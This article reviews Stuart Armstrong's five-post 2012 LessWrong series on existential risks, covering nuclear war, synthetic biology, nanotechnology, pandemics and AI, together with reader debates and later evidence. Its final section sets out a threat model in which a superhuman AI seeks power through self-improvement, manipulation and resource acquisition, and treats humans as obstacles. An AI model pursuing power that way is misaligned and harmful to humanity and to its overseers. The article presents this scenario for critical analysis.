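# Stuart Armstrong's "Mini advent calendar of Xrisks" (LessWrong, December 2012)

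## The five posts and what they meant by existential risk

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of some other drastic and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the first week of December 2012, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), published *Mini advent calendar of Xrisks*, a series of five very short posts on the web forum LessWrong. Each post covered one of the "big five" risks: nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, pandemics and artificial intelligence. AI came last, and Armstrong called it the most fearsome if it came to pass.

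### Armstrong, the institute and the forum

Armstrong was a mathematician with an Oxford doctorate in geometry. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Stuart Armstrong*, his past research interests include comparing existential risks, their probabilities and the ways they interact. FHI hired him in about 2011 to do technical work on AI safety. (His colleague Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives 2011 and 2012 for the hiring of Armstrong and Daniel Dewey.) The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced his paper with Kaj Sotala on how people predict, or fail to predict, the arrival of AI. He was still publishing on AI safety in 2025, according to a computer-science bibliography, *Stuart Armstrong*, which lists his work on defences against jailbreaks, the tricks that get chatbots past their safeguards.

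The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a small group of philosophers, mathematicians and others to work on large questions about humanity's future. By 2012 it was turning towards AI. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and Sandberg recalls that its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew its staff's contracts.

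LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that began in 2006 as part of FHI's outreach. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, counted the forum among its movement-building programmes. The forum's readers already accepted that AI belonged on a list of this kind, and Armstrong introduced the last entry, on AI, as the one that people there "would have suspected".

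### What counts as existential

Armstrong didn't define "existential risk" in any of the five entries. He could assume readers knew the term, since Bostrom, his director, had introduced it. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) kept both parts of the definition and specified that the potential is for *desirable* development.

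The most important word in the definition is "permanently". Suppose a plague kills 95% of the seven billion people alive in 2012, leaving 350 million. If their descendants rebuild, the plague is the worst disaster in history but not an existential catastrophe. It is a global catastrophe, meaning a disaster on a world scale from which humanity could recover. A disaster that killed only one person in ten would be existential if it somehow prevented the survivors and all their descendants from ever regaining what they lost.

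(Usage does wobble. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom and Milan Ćirković using "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for anything that might do serious damage to human well-being worldwide. On that usage existential risks are a kind of global catastrophic risk. The narrower sense, with recovery built in, is the useful one for sorting Armstrong's five.)

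Bostrom takes his reason for drawing the line at recovery, rather than at some number of deaths, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He himself thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because killing the last one per cent also prevents all of later human history. By Bostrom's rough estimate, an Earth that stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at a time, would support 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. The 95% plague kills about 6.7 billion people. Extinction would therefore eliminate over a million times as many lives as the plague, and Bostrom regards the figure as conservative because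 it leaves out space colonisation.

The arithmetic depends on counting a life that might exist in the distant future the same as one that exists now. Bostrom acknowledges that this is a simplifying assumption, and he notes that the philosopher James Lenman thinks it mostly doesn't matter when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon. Someone who agrees with Lenman can still use the term, because Bostrom's definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered.

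Bostrom's 2012 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible. In "flawed realization", humanity reaches maturity but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of what it could have achieved. In "subsequent ruination", humanity makes a good start at maturity, but things later go irreversibly wrong. The disaster that kills one in ten and blocks recovery belongs under stagnation, where Bostrom calls it "unrecovered collapse". He would expect survivors to rebuild eventually even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse has to explain why they wouldn't. Some critical resource might be gone for good, or tiny groups might have learned how to bring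 down any civilisation that arises.

Readers of the *Mini advent calendar of Xrisks* disagreed about what counts as an existential risk under the first entry, on nuclear war. One commenter refused to count a disaster as an x-risk just because people might not get back to present-day technology. Another answered that big asteroids hit every hundred million years or so, and that a civilisation stuck for ever at a late-nineteenth-century level has no defence against them, so it is "simply dead and doesn't know it". The objector replied that the x-risk is then the asteroid, not the war, and that otherwise poverty would qualify too and the term would lose its meaning. The other side then cited Bostrom and asked whether anyone would really say that famine had ended the species if a nuclear war left ten people alive and they starved.

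The objector was wrong about the terminology, at least by Bostrom's definition, which has included permanent loss of potential since 2002. But the objection has some force, because if every setback that left humanity a little more exposed to the next one counted, the category would have no clear boundary. The requirement that the loss be permanent provides one, but permanence is the hardest part to establish in advance. *Nuclear winter a reminder*, another LessWrong post, similarly places the existential danger of a nuclear winter in the collapse of society into small, vulnerable groups that might never recover, not directly in the cold.

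Where Armstrong addressed the question, he mostly wrote as if "existential" meant extinction. In the nuclear war entry he described weapons that could destroy "our species", and in the AI entry he wrote of the eradication of its last members. He was less explicit in the other three entries, where he wrote of extremely deadly bioweapons, of economic upheaval and new arsenals, and of a plague with a huge casualty rate. All of these could describe a global catastrophe short of extinction. In those three entries, he called the danger existential only in the standard opening line.

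Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life originating on Earth, not *Homo sapiens*, because he sees no reason why a biological species should be what matters. An AI that killed every human being might itself be such life, so the disaster Armstrong had in mind may not count as extinction in Bostrom's sense. It can still be existential, as what Bostrom calls a flawed realization. One of his examples is a future in which machines with no conscious experience replace biological minds, so that there is great wealth and nobody to enjoy it.

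### The form and dates of the entries

Each entry opens by announcing "The FHI's mini advent calendar", a countdown through the big five, and introducing the day's risk in a few words (nuclear war is "an old favourite", synthetic biology "new, exciting"). Armstrong then rates the "current understanding" of the risk and gives a phrase for its "most worrying aspect". Two or three paragraphs of argument follow, between 140 and 230 words in all. He named no papers in them.

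| Date (2012) | Risk | Current understanding | Most worrying aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December | Nuclear war | medium-high | "the missiles and bombs are already out there" |
| 4 December | Synthetic biology | medium-low | "hackers experimenting with our basic biology" |
| 5 December | Nanotechnology | low | "the good stuff and the bad stuff are the same thing" |
| 6 December | Pandemics | high | "the past evidence points to a risky future" |
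| 7 December | Artificial intelligence | very low | "likely to cause total (not partial) human extinction" |

Armstrong posted the first two entries on the same day, then one a day. GreaterWrong (2012), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the nuclear war entry at 11:13 on the morning of 4 December, synthetic biology two minutes later, and the AI entry on the morning of Friday 7 December. Armstrong gave no reason for posting two on the first day, but it let him finish in time for a conference.

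Armstrong began the AI entry by mentioning that FHI was starting a conference on the same subject, "AGI-12/AGI-impacts", the next day. (The advertised dates were 7 to 11 December, so there may have been some sort of opening on Friday the 7th.) AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can think at or above human level in all areas. AGI-12 was the fifth in an annual series of scientific meetings on how to build such machines, and AGI-Impacts, its second part, was about how they would affect the world. Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) places AGI-Impacts at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December, names FHI and the school's own programme on future technology as organisers, and lists among the conference's questions how best to predict the impact of superintelligent machines. FHI had held its first conference explicitly about AI only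 in January 2011, by Sandberg's account, and AGI-Impacts was its successor.

The calendar was one of several things Armstrong posted in the run-up to the conference. On 22 November he had advertised late places there, and the next day, according to GreaterWrong, he posted "Breakdown of existential risks".

Armstrong did not explain how FHI chose these five. In a paper of the same year, Bostrom worried that new research money would go to minor risks that are easy for established disciplines to study, at the expense of far more important ones. Among the more important risks, he named machine superintelligence, advanced molecular nanotechnology, totalitarianism, future synthetic biology and risks connected with the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation. His list includes three of Armstrong's five but omits nuclear war and pandemics. Armstrong's calendar omits totalitarianism, which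 could lock humanity into permanent stagnation without killing everyone. Bostrom was listing neglected areas, not a top five, so the two lists don't contradict each other, but their differences suggest that "the big five" was a convenient selection rather than a settled result of the institute's research.

### What the understanding rating measures

Armstrong did not say what "current understanding" meant either. It most naturally means how much people know about the risk. It can't mean the size of the danger, because he gave pandemics the highest rating and AI, the risk he found most fearsome, the lowest. The ratings then match how much evidence there was to study. Pandemics have a record going back centuries. Nuclear weapons exist, and there are histories of the crises in which states nearly used them. Synthetic biology was a young field in 2012, and nobody had built the manufacturing technology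 in the nanotechnology entry or a human-level AI.

It is less clear whose understanding the "medium-high" describes. When a commenter on the nuclear war entry reported that someone who had written recent nuclear winter papers thought the existential part of the risk was very small, someone from FHI's side conceded that the institute might have to revise its rankings. FHI had nobody working on nuclear war and had not fully analysed it. So the "medium-high" must describe what the world at large knew, if it describes anything very exact, and can't have been a report on FHI's own research.

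No entry gives the probability that the disaster will happen, or that it will cause extinction if it does. Bostrom measures how serious a risk is by its scope (how many people it threatens), its severity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability. Armstrong says something about scope and severity but almost nothing about probability, so the countdown can't serve as a ranking by likelihood. Some estimates were already available. Bostrom reports that people who had looked into the question typically put the total existential risk for the century at 10–20%, and that an informal poll of experts on global catastrophic risks had produced a median of 19% for human extinction before 2100. He also warns that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. Leaving them out of a 200-word post was defensible, but someone who read only the calendar would not know whether FHI thought any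 of the five risks likely.

A low rating for understanding is no comfort, on Bostrom's view of probability. An unexplored cave is unsafe for you if you can't tell whether there is a lion in it. He makes the point more exactly for cases where someone *has* done an analysis and found the danger tiny. Write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the analysis being sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

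In an invented example, an analysis estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is one in a hundred. The possibility that the analysis is sound contributes about one in a million to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is wrong contributes one in a hundred thousand. The overall risk is therefore about eleven times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. For pandemics, which Armstrong rated "high", there was at least a historical record to check an analysis against, while for AI, which he rated "very low", there was hardly any analysis to check.

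## Nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and pandemics

Armstrong introduced each of the first four risks as existential. But a disaster that causes mass death would not necessarily cause extinction, and many of the arguments readers had with him under these entries were about that distinction.

### Nuclear war

Armstrong wrote that nuclear arsenals were shrinking, states had tighter control over the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, and there was more peace and cooperation than before. Even so, he called nuclear weapons "the easiest method for our species to destroy itself".

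Some of his reasons concerned how likely a war was. Nuclear weapons had spread to smaller states in unstable regions, where someone might use them and start an escalation. There had also been near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Petrov incident of 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly suspected that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. To argue that a war could kill everyone, Armstrong relied on nuclear winter: soot from burning cities spreads into a dark cloud around the world, crops fail, and people starve far from any explosion. He added that governments were letting emergency food and fuel reserves run down, and that there were few refuges where some people could outlast a war.

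The best objection in the thread came from a commenter who had questioned one of the scientists behind the nuclear winter research a month earlier and had published the answers as *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012). The scientist was Luke Oman. In 2007 he, Alan Robock and Georgiy Stenchikov had modelled a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, and they found falls in temperature and sunlight severe enough to threaten billions of people with famine. Oman nevertheless put the chance that such a war would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. (That is the chance *given* the war, so the overall risk is smaller still.)

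Oman's closest comparison was the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which humans survived and which may have disturbed the climate about as much. He also expected the Southern Hemisphere to suffer less, since most of the soot would enter the atmosphere in the north. People in places like New Zealand could live by fishing and by farming with little fuel or fertiliser. He put the smallest population that could sustain the species at between 1,000 and 5,000. On the higher figure, a war in 2012 would have had to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to cause extinction.

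Someone replying for FHI objected that the estimate ignored anthropic bias, the distortion that arises because only survivors can examine the past. Suppose every eruption like Toba had an even chance of wiping out our ancestors. Anyone alive today would still find that their ancestors had survived them all, so we can't infer from a perfect record of survival that each eruption was nearly harmless. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with Toba, but it doesn't affect the argument about fishing and southern islands, and it isn't evidence that the risk is large. Oman also had doubts about his estimate, because he had never made one of this kind before and newer papers suggested that Toba had cooled the climate less than he assumed. If a smaller shock than he thought had nearly wiped out humanity, the risk from nuclear winter would be significantly higher.

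Another commenter thought nuclear war was on lists like this only because of "media manipulation". At the height of the Cold War, with about ten times as many weapons deployed, the US military expected a full exchange to kill 30–40% of Americans, which is horrific but far from extinction. The commenter, a programmer, also distrusted the nuclear winter models, because a simulation of such a complex system is unreliable unless it is repeatedly tested against real events, and nobody can run a test war. Others replied that volcanoes provide a partial test (the eruption of Tambora in 1815 led to a "Year Without A Summer"), although they mainly throw up rock ash, which behaves differently from soot. Scientists can also test parts of the model separately, such as how soot rises and how much sunlight it absorbs.

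Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes collapse without recovery, which Armstrong's entry didn't mention. One commenter argued that industrial society had developed using easily reached coal and oil, much of which has now been burned. What remains tends to lie deeper or need advanced technology to extract, so if a war reduced survivors to a level below that of about 1900, they might never recover. A critic answered that the world still has huge deposits of fossil fuels, and another reader that the survivors would have twentieth-century textbooks. But textbooks leave out a lot of practical know-how. China, for example, had struggled for decades to make its own high-performance jet engines. The commenter who raised the problem admitted that LessWrong had reached no consensus on it. Sandberg was researching related questions, including the smallest population that can sustain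 technology.

The latest full scientific assessment is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), written by a committee of scientists at the request of the US Congress. The committee traced the effects of nuclear war from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and found that uncertainty builds up at every step. It considered the climate modelling relatively robust, and found the largest gaps in what would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, and how ecosystems and people would react. The programmer in the *Mini advent calendar of Xrisks* thread was therefore right that the projections are uncertain, but seems to have attributed the uncertainty to the wrong part of the modelling.

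The National Academies committee's largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, whereas many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands. The committee notes that all its scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere, which fits Oman's reason for expecting survivors in the south. But it did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and didn't say what any scenario would lead to, so it gives no new number to compare with his.

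According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the main dispute is whether soot would reach the stratosphere. Soot there stays above the weather for years, and studies largely agree that a large amount would cool the whole globe. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally expected this to happen, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

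Estimates of the death toll from a nuclear war still range "from none to Earth's population", according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon. Toon thinks deaths from famine and social breakdown could approach the planet's population. He also warns that stockpiles are growing again, so Armstrong's good news about arsenals is out of date. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* adds that even a "limited" exchange could bring down food, water and power systems far from the fighting. Together these sources make a strong case for a global catastrophe, but the case for extinction still depends on either a much worse winter than Oman expected or a permanent collapse.

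### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the construction and control of new biological systems. Armstrong worried that people could combine functions found in different organisms into "extremely deadly bioweapons", and that amateur "bio-hackers" were already experimenting for the kudos. He also warned that people might destroy whole parts of an ecosystem, whether for profit, as terrorism or by accident. He saw no easy way to separate the danger from the medical benefits, because the precision needed to kill cancer cells could also be used to attack healthy ones. He accused the field of being extremely lax about safety and culturally resistant to regulation.

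He gave no evidence for that last charge. When a reader asked for more detailed discussions of the risk, the person who replied said there was "very little info" and that they had been going through papers that day but didn't trust their quality. Armstrong also imagined a weapon that targets only people with a particular gene. This example works against the argument that the risk could cause extinction, because such a weapon would spare everyone else.

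A commenter who claimed to be a synthetic biologist answered the charge of laxity with "I don't do that kind of synthetic biology." The commenter compared blaming the whole field for a super-plague to blaming computer science for unfriendly AI (a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human welfare), when the vast majority of the work is harmless. That may well be true, but the danger depends on the worst project in the field. When pressed, the commenter thought a small group could already cause millions of deaths, though not extinction.

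Another reader's objection is more damaging to Armstrong's case. Natural microorganisms have been evolving rapidly for a very long time without killing everyone, and the reader thought an artificial plague would have no special advantage until people could design organisms better than evolution does, which would probably take a couple of decades. Even then, the reader considered total mortality "just about impossible". Going from millions of deaths to extinction would take something closer to the speculative nanotechnology in Armstrong's next entry than to normal biology.

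The reply was that designers wouldn't have to beat evolution, because they could use it, and the dangerous traits already exist in nature. Someone then pointed out that improving one of those traits tends to weaken another. This commenter thought the existential potential was "a lot smaller than the catastrophic risk potential, but not negligible", which seems about right given what the thread established. Natural selection doesn't aim for maximum harm, but people can, so the history of natural disease is only weak reassurance about deliberate misuse.

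More than half of the reader's "couple of decades" had passed by 2026, and no engineered disease is known to have caused anything like the disaster Armstrong feared. But the worry has become more mainstream. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building one hypothetical kind of synthetic organism, because it might spread through ecosystems with little to stop it. Some of them had earlier hoped to build it themselves, so at least some researchers in the field are willing to accept restraint.

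### Nanotechnology

Ordinary nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter on the scale of atoms and molecules, already has hundreds of applications, according to GreaterWrong's topic page *Nanotechnology*. Armstrong meant the much more ambitious version Eric Drexler proposed, in which miniature production lines build things by controlling individual chemical reactions.

If this worked, small organisations might produce as much as whole countries did in 2012. Trade relationships would collapse, and places that weren't expecting it would face sudden unemployment and poverty. The same machines could make new weapons in large numbers. Armstrong thought they would also undermine disarmament, since a country with no weapons might assemble an arsenal of cruise missiles, for example, within a day. Rivals would no longer have years to respond if they caught a country rearming, and a clean inspection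 couldn't guarantee that the country would still be unarmed the next day, so each side would have a reason to arm first.

One commenter saw little in nanotechnology besides faster versions of existing trends. The commenter argued that ordinary progress in automation could also bring cheap manufacturing and drones, so anyone who singles out nanotechnology has to explain why it would outpace the trend. Another reader theorized that it would speed up medicine, computing, materials, robotics and manufacturing all at once, so inventors could introduce large changes faster than governments or the public could adapt.

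That reply assumes molecular assemblers would arrive suddenly, but a third commenter expected them to arrive gradually. The commenter argued that the first ones would be crude, unreliable and expensive, and would still need energy and raw materials. The commenter also pointed out that computer chips take months and millions of dollars to make, and that desktop printers never replaced the printing press. Someone replied that Drexler had worked out scenarios in which the change is extremely rapid, and that these were based on solid science as far as they could tell. The disagreement ended there because nobody in the thread went through Drexler's calculations.

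Even a sudden change might not be an existential risk by itself. When a reader asked whether economic disruption could really destroy humanity, the answer was "Not on its own". Combined with unprecedented manufacturing capacity, it could lead to devastating wars, which might go on for ever if weapons stayed cheap and easy to make. This is the discussion's only explicit link between Armstrong's economic argument and an existential outcome. Perpetual war might count as what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, but Armstrong didn't make that argument in the entry, and nobody showed why exhaustion, conquest or a treaty wouldn't eventually end the fighting.

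Several readers had expected a different danger, "grey goo", in which tiny machines copy themselves out of control and consume the living world. Armstrong left it out, although it would be a direct route to extinction. The explanation in the thread was that a machine designed from scratch would have to outcompete bacteria and other organisms, which already compete for the available energy and materials. Designers could start from existing organisms instead, but then the risk belongs under synthetic biology.

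One commenter agreed that an early accident was unlikely but didn't think self-replicating machines would stay hard to build, because engineers can use things that microbes can't, such as central computers and concentrated power sources. So a government might one day build them deliberately as a weapon. Another commenter suggested that runaway machines were a case of unfriendly AI, but someone pointed out that this doesn't quite work, because a machine can copy itself without general intelligence.

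Nobody had built Drexler's factories by 2026. LessWrong writers kept debating the idea in posts such as "Grey Goo Requires AI" (2021) and "grey goo is unlikely" (2023). The nanotechnology entry has the weakest connection to extinction of the four, because Armstrong described an unstable world without saying how it would end.

### Pandemics

In the fourth entry Armstrong made a mathematical claim: death rates from infectious diseases "follow a power law with a very low exponent". Write $X$ for the number of people a plague kills. A power law means that, for large plagues,

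$$P(X > x) \propto x^{-a},$$

where $a$ is the exponent. Armstrong gave no value for it, but suppose $a = 0.5$. A plague 100 times larger is then only 10 times rarer, because $100^{0.5} = 10$. If $a$ were 2, it would be 10,000 times rarer. With an exponent as low as 0.5, the rare giants also account for most of the expected deaths: plagues in each tenfold range of size kill about three times as many people in the long run as those in the range below. So a history of mostly small outbreaks would be little comfort.

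One commenter asked whether Armstrong had considered the criticisms by "Cosma" (evidently the statistician Cosma Shalizi) of many claims to have found power laws. The usual problem is that several kinds of curve look alike where data are plentiful, but some drop much faster beyond that range, and extinction lies well beyond it. Armstrong replied, "No, thanks for pointing that out", but added that the critic hadn't looked directly at epidemics.

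Another objection applies even if the power law fits every plague on record. A commenter suggested that killing off a large species is like cooling something to absolute zero, because each further step gets harder. People differ in their genes, health and way of life, so a disease that kills the first 90% still has to overcome whatever protected the other 10%. The commenter proposed measuring a plague that leaves a fraction $k$ of the population alive by $-\log k$ instead of by the number of dead. The two measures nearly agree for plagues that kill up to a tenth of humanity, so past data can't show which fits better. They diverge for plagues that kill almost everyone, as this illustration with $a = 0.5$ and a population of seven billion shows.

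| Plague kills | Times rarer than a 1% plague, counting deaths | Times rarer, using $-\log k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 8 |
| 99% | 10 | 21 |
| All but 5,000 people | 10 | 37 |
| Everyone | 10 | infinitely |

If severity is measured by deaths, a plague that kills everyone is barely rarer than one that kills 99% of people, which is hard to believe. The commenter's measure corrects this, but less than one might expect. A plague that leaves 5,000 people alive is only 37 times rarer than one that kills 1%, because the exponent is so low. With $a = 1$, it would be about 1,400 times rarer. The result therefore depends heavily on the exponent, which Armstrong didn't give.

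The past pandemics that Armstrong called "close calls" didn't come close to causing human extinction. By his figures, the Spanish influenza of 1918 infected 27% of all humans and killed one in ten of those, or 2.7% of humanity. The Black Death killed around half of Europe, but Europe was only part of the world. A commenter added that people in 1918 were often malnourished and had no antibiotics or antiviral drugs, and that rich countries had far lower death rates than poor ones.

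Armstrong also argued that the traits of an ultimately deadly infection already exist in the wild, in separate diseases. One reader compared this to fearing an animal with the killing power of a tiger and the numbers of ants. A disease that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread, and natural selection tends to favour strains that keep them alive for longer. Another commenter objected that a virus could still evolve to wipe out its hosts and then itself, because evolution has no foresight. When asked for a species that a plague had driven extinct in nature, readers gave examples that fell short of extinction. Blight had all but eliminated the American chestnut, and a contagious cancer had cut the number of Tasmanian devils by 70% since 1996.

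The commenter who had asked for examples then cited FHI's own survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimate of the chance that a natural pandemic would kill off humanity was 0.05%, compared with 19% for all causes. The commenter thought the existential risk was somewhat higher, since a social collapse might be permanent, but still small compared with the risk from artificial diseases. The reply for FHI was that pandemics "still" made "the top five in our current estimation", with no figure or explanation of why the survey was wrong. The commenter answered that permanent totalitarianism ought to rank higher.

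Covid-19 has since borne out part of Armstrong's warning, as it spread fast and many countries weren't ready for it. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of humanity. By Armstrong's figures, the 1918 influenza killed about fourteen times that share. A pandemic the size of Covid-19 fits his power law and a curve that falls away long before extinction equally well.

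## Why AI was ranked the most fearsome

Readers commenting on the first four entries repeatedly asked how a disaster that killed most people would kill the rest. Armstrong focused the fifth entry on that problem, because his main worry about AI was that it was "likely to cause total (not partial) human extinction".

### Severity and likelihood

Armstrong called AI the most fearsome risk "should it come to pass", which is a claim about severity, meaning how likely the disaster is to end in extinction once it has begun. He didn't claim that an AI disaster was the likeliest of the five. For any one kind of disaster,

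$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{disaster}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{disaster}).$$

In a hypothetical example, a war has a 20% chance of happening this century and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it does, so the risk of extinction from it is 1%. A rogue machine has only a 0.5% chance of appearing but an 80% chance of killing everyone if it does, so the risk from it is 0.4%. The machine is the smaller threat, even though it would be sixteen times as likely as the war to kill everyone if it occurred. If its chance of appearing were 5%, the risk from it would be 4%, well above the war's.

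Armstrong described the second factor as "likely" but didn't estimate the first, because he thought it very hard to predict when or if anyone could build such a machine. Someone could accept his ranking and still worry more about nuclear bombs. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which doesn't contradict Armstrong.

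A countdown also implies some order among the other four risks, and Armstrong never said what it was. It can't be the probability of extinction, because natural pandemics stand fourth, next to AI, and FHI thought nature a minor source of existential risk. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff reasoned that humanity had survived natural hazards for so long that the risk from them over a couple of centuries must be rather small. They expected most of the biggest risks to come from future technology. (Someone replying for FHI had distrusted this kind of argument from survival in the nuclear war thread, but the institute added that direct study of particular natural hazards supported the same conclusion.)

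*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the FHI survey that a commenter cited under the pandemics entry, asked the conference's participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100 at three levels of death toll. The table below gives the median answers for the nearest equivalents of Armstrong's five risks, in his order. The last column divides the extinction figure by the figure for a billion deaths.

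| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |

Natural pandemics rank last for extinction by a wide margin and first for a million deaths, where AI ranks last, so the countdown follows neither the likelihood of extinction nor the likelihood that a disaster begins. Without the pandemic row, though, the last column rises steadily from nuclear war to AI. Armstrong stated only AI's rank, but he may have arranged the risks by roughly increasing severity and put pandemics in the wrong place. The pattern could have several explanations, however, because the extinction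 column also never falls once pandemics are removed, and Armstrong's ratings for understanding get steadily worse.

The survey supports that rank. AI merely ties with nanotech weapons on the chance of extinction, but it is the only risk for which the median for extinction is as high as the median for a billion deaths. Respondents apparently saw little room between a very bad AI disaster and a final one. (The 100% is rough. Each column has its own median, so the ratio isn't what the typical respondent would have said about an AI that had already killed a billion people.)

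Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected several biases, including people's tendency to give a danger more weight when a questionnaire lists it separately. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much that kind of selection can matter. Before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The median AI researcher answered 5% to a very similar question in 2023.

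### The argument in the AI entry

Armstrong gave some reason for the first two steps of his argument but asserted most of the others. He supplied part of the missing reasoning three years later in Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Dennis Pamlin of the foundation managed the project, and Armstrong wrote the chapter on the individual risks.

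He began the 2012 entry with what humans have done, such as walking on the moon and building nuclear weapons and a worldwide economy. He credited all this to "the tiny difference in brain size" between humans and the other great apes, and asked what an intelligence at or above the human level might achieve. ("Tiny" is an odd word for it, since a human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's.)

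A reader answered that culture may explain human power better. People build on what earlier generations learned, and some theorists think culture caused larger brains more than the reverse. Many whales and dolphins have enormous brains and probably complex cultures too, so the reader suspected that thumbs and life on land also contributed.

This is a good objection to the inference that slightly more brain brings vastly more power. It is less reassuring about AI, because a system trained on human writing starts out with a large part of human culture, and every copy of it has whatever the original learned. The point about thumbs may be stronger, because an AI with no body needs people or other machines to act for it, at least at first.

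Armstrong committed to very little about when human-level AI would arrive. One reader agreed that nobody could say when but was surprised that Armstrong doubted whether it would. In 2015 Armstrong still wrote that it might come much sooner or much later than expected, if at all.

The "if" looked much less open by 2026. In May and June of that year, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts to consider a scenario in which AI could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In *Is The World Ending?*, Anderson (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. To give that estimate, he must think that an AI capable of this could exist by then.

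Armstrong next argued that even a human-level AI, "trained and copied again and again", could replace workers in most industries and cause mass unemployment at the very least. Companies now routinely train a model once and run as many copies as their computers can handle. Mass unemployment had not followed by 2026, and in the slower of the forecasting project's scenarios, AI is still a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. But the argument for extinction doesn't depend on this claim. Armstrong himself called the disruption minor compared with the power that an above-human AI could accumulate.

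He named three ways it might do so, through new technology, social manipulation or careful planning, but didn't say why it would get so far ahead. He gave a reason in his 2015 chapter. An AI that became good at computer research could improve its own design, and the improved version would be even better at making improvements. The result might be an "intelligence explosion".

Whether one AI system can pull far ahead of everyone else depends on the returns to intelligence. If each gain makes the next one harder to get, Armstrong expected many AIs of different abilities, with economic upheaval and perhaps wars fought with AI. Those dangers are serious, but they resemble the ones in his nanotechnology entry. The case for calling AI uniquely severe is much stronger if one system can pull far ahead, and Armstrong took that possibility for granted in the 2012 entry.

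Armstrong also asserted that such an AI would pursue its own goals and regard humans as "an annoying obstacle". His argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious, although "annoying" suggests it. He explained in 2015 that more resources and intelligence are useful for almost any goal, so an AI would probably seek both, whatever its final goal. Unless its goals covered the survival and value of humanity "in exhaustive detail", it would build a world without humans or without anything that makes human life meaningful.

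The claim that an AI's goals must be specified in exhaustive detail is doubtful. It implies that an AI with nearly the right goals would be about as dangerous as one with the wrong goals, but Armstrong acknowledged later in the same chapter that partly friendly goals might sometimes be enough.

### Values in code

The entry's account of safety is its most dated part. Armstrong thought a safe AI would need "very careful, bug-free programming", and that somebody would have to work out how to put concepts such as love and human rights into code.

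Engineers build the leading AI systems of 2026 by writing a program that adjusts billions of numbers until a network does well on its training examples. Whatever the network has learned about love is spread through those numbers, and no programmer had to define the word. The systems can discuss love and human rights at length, so getting human concepts into a machine turned out to be much easier than Armstrong expected.

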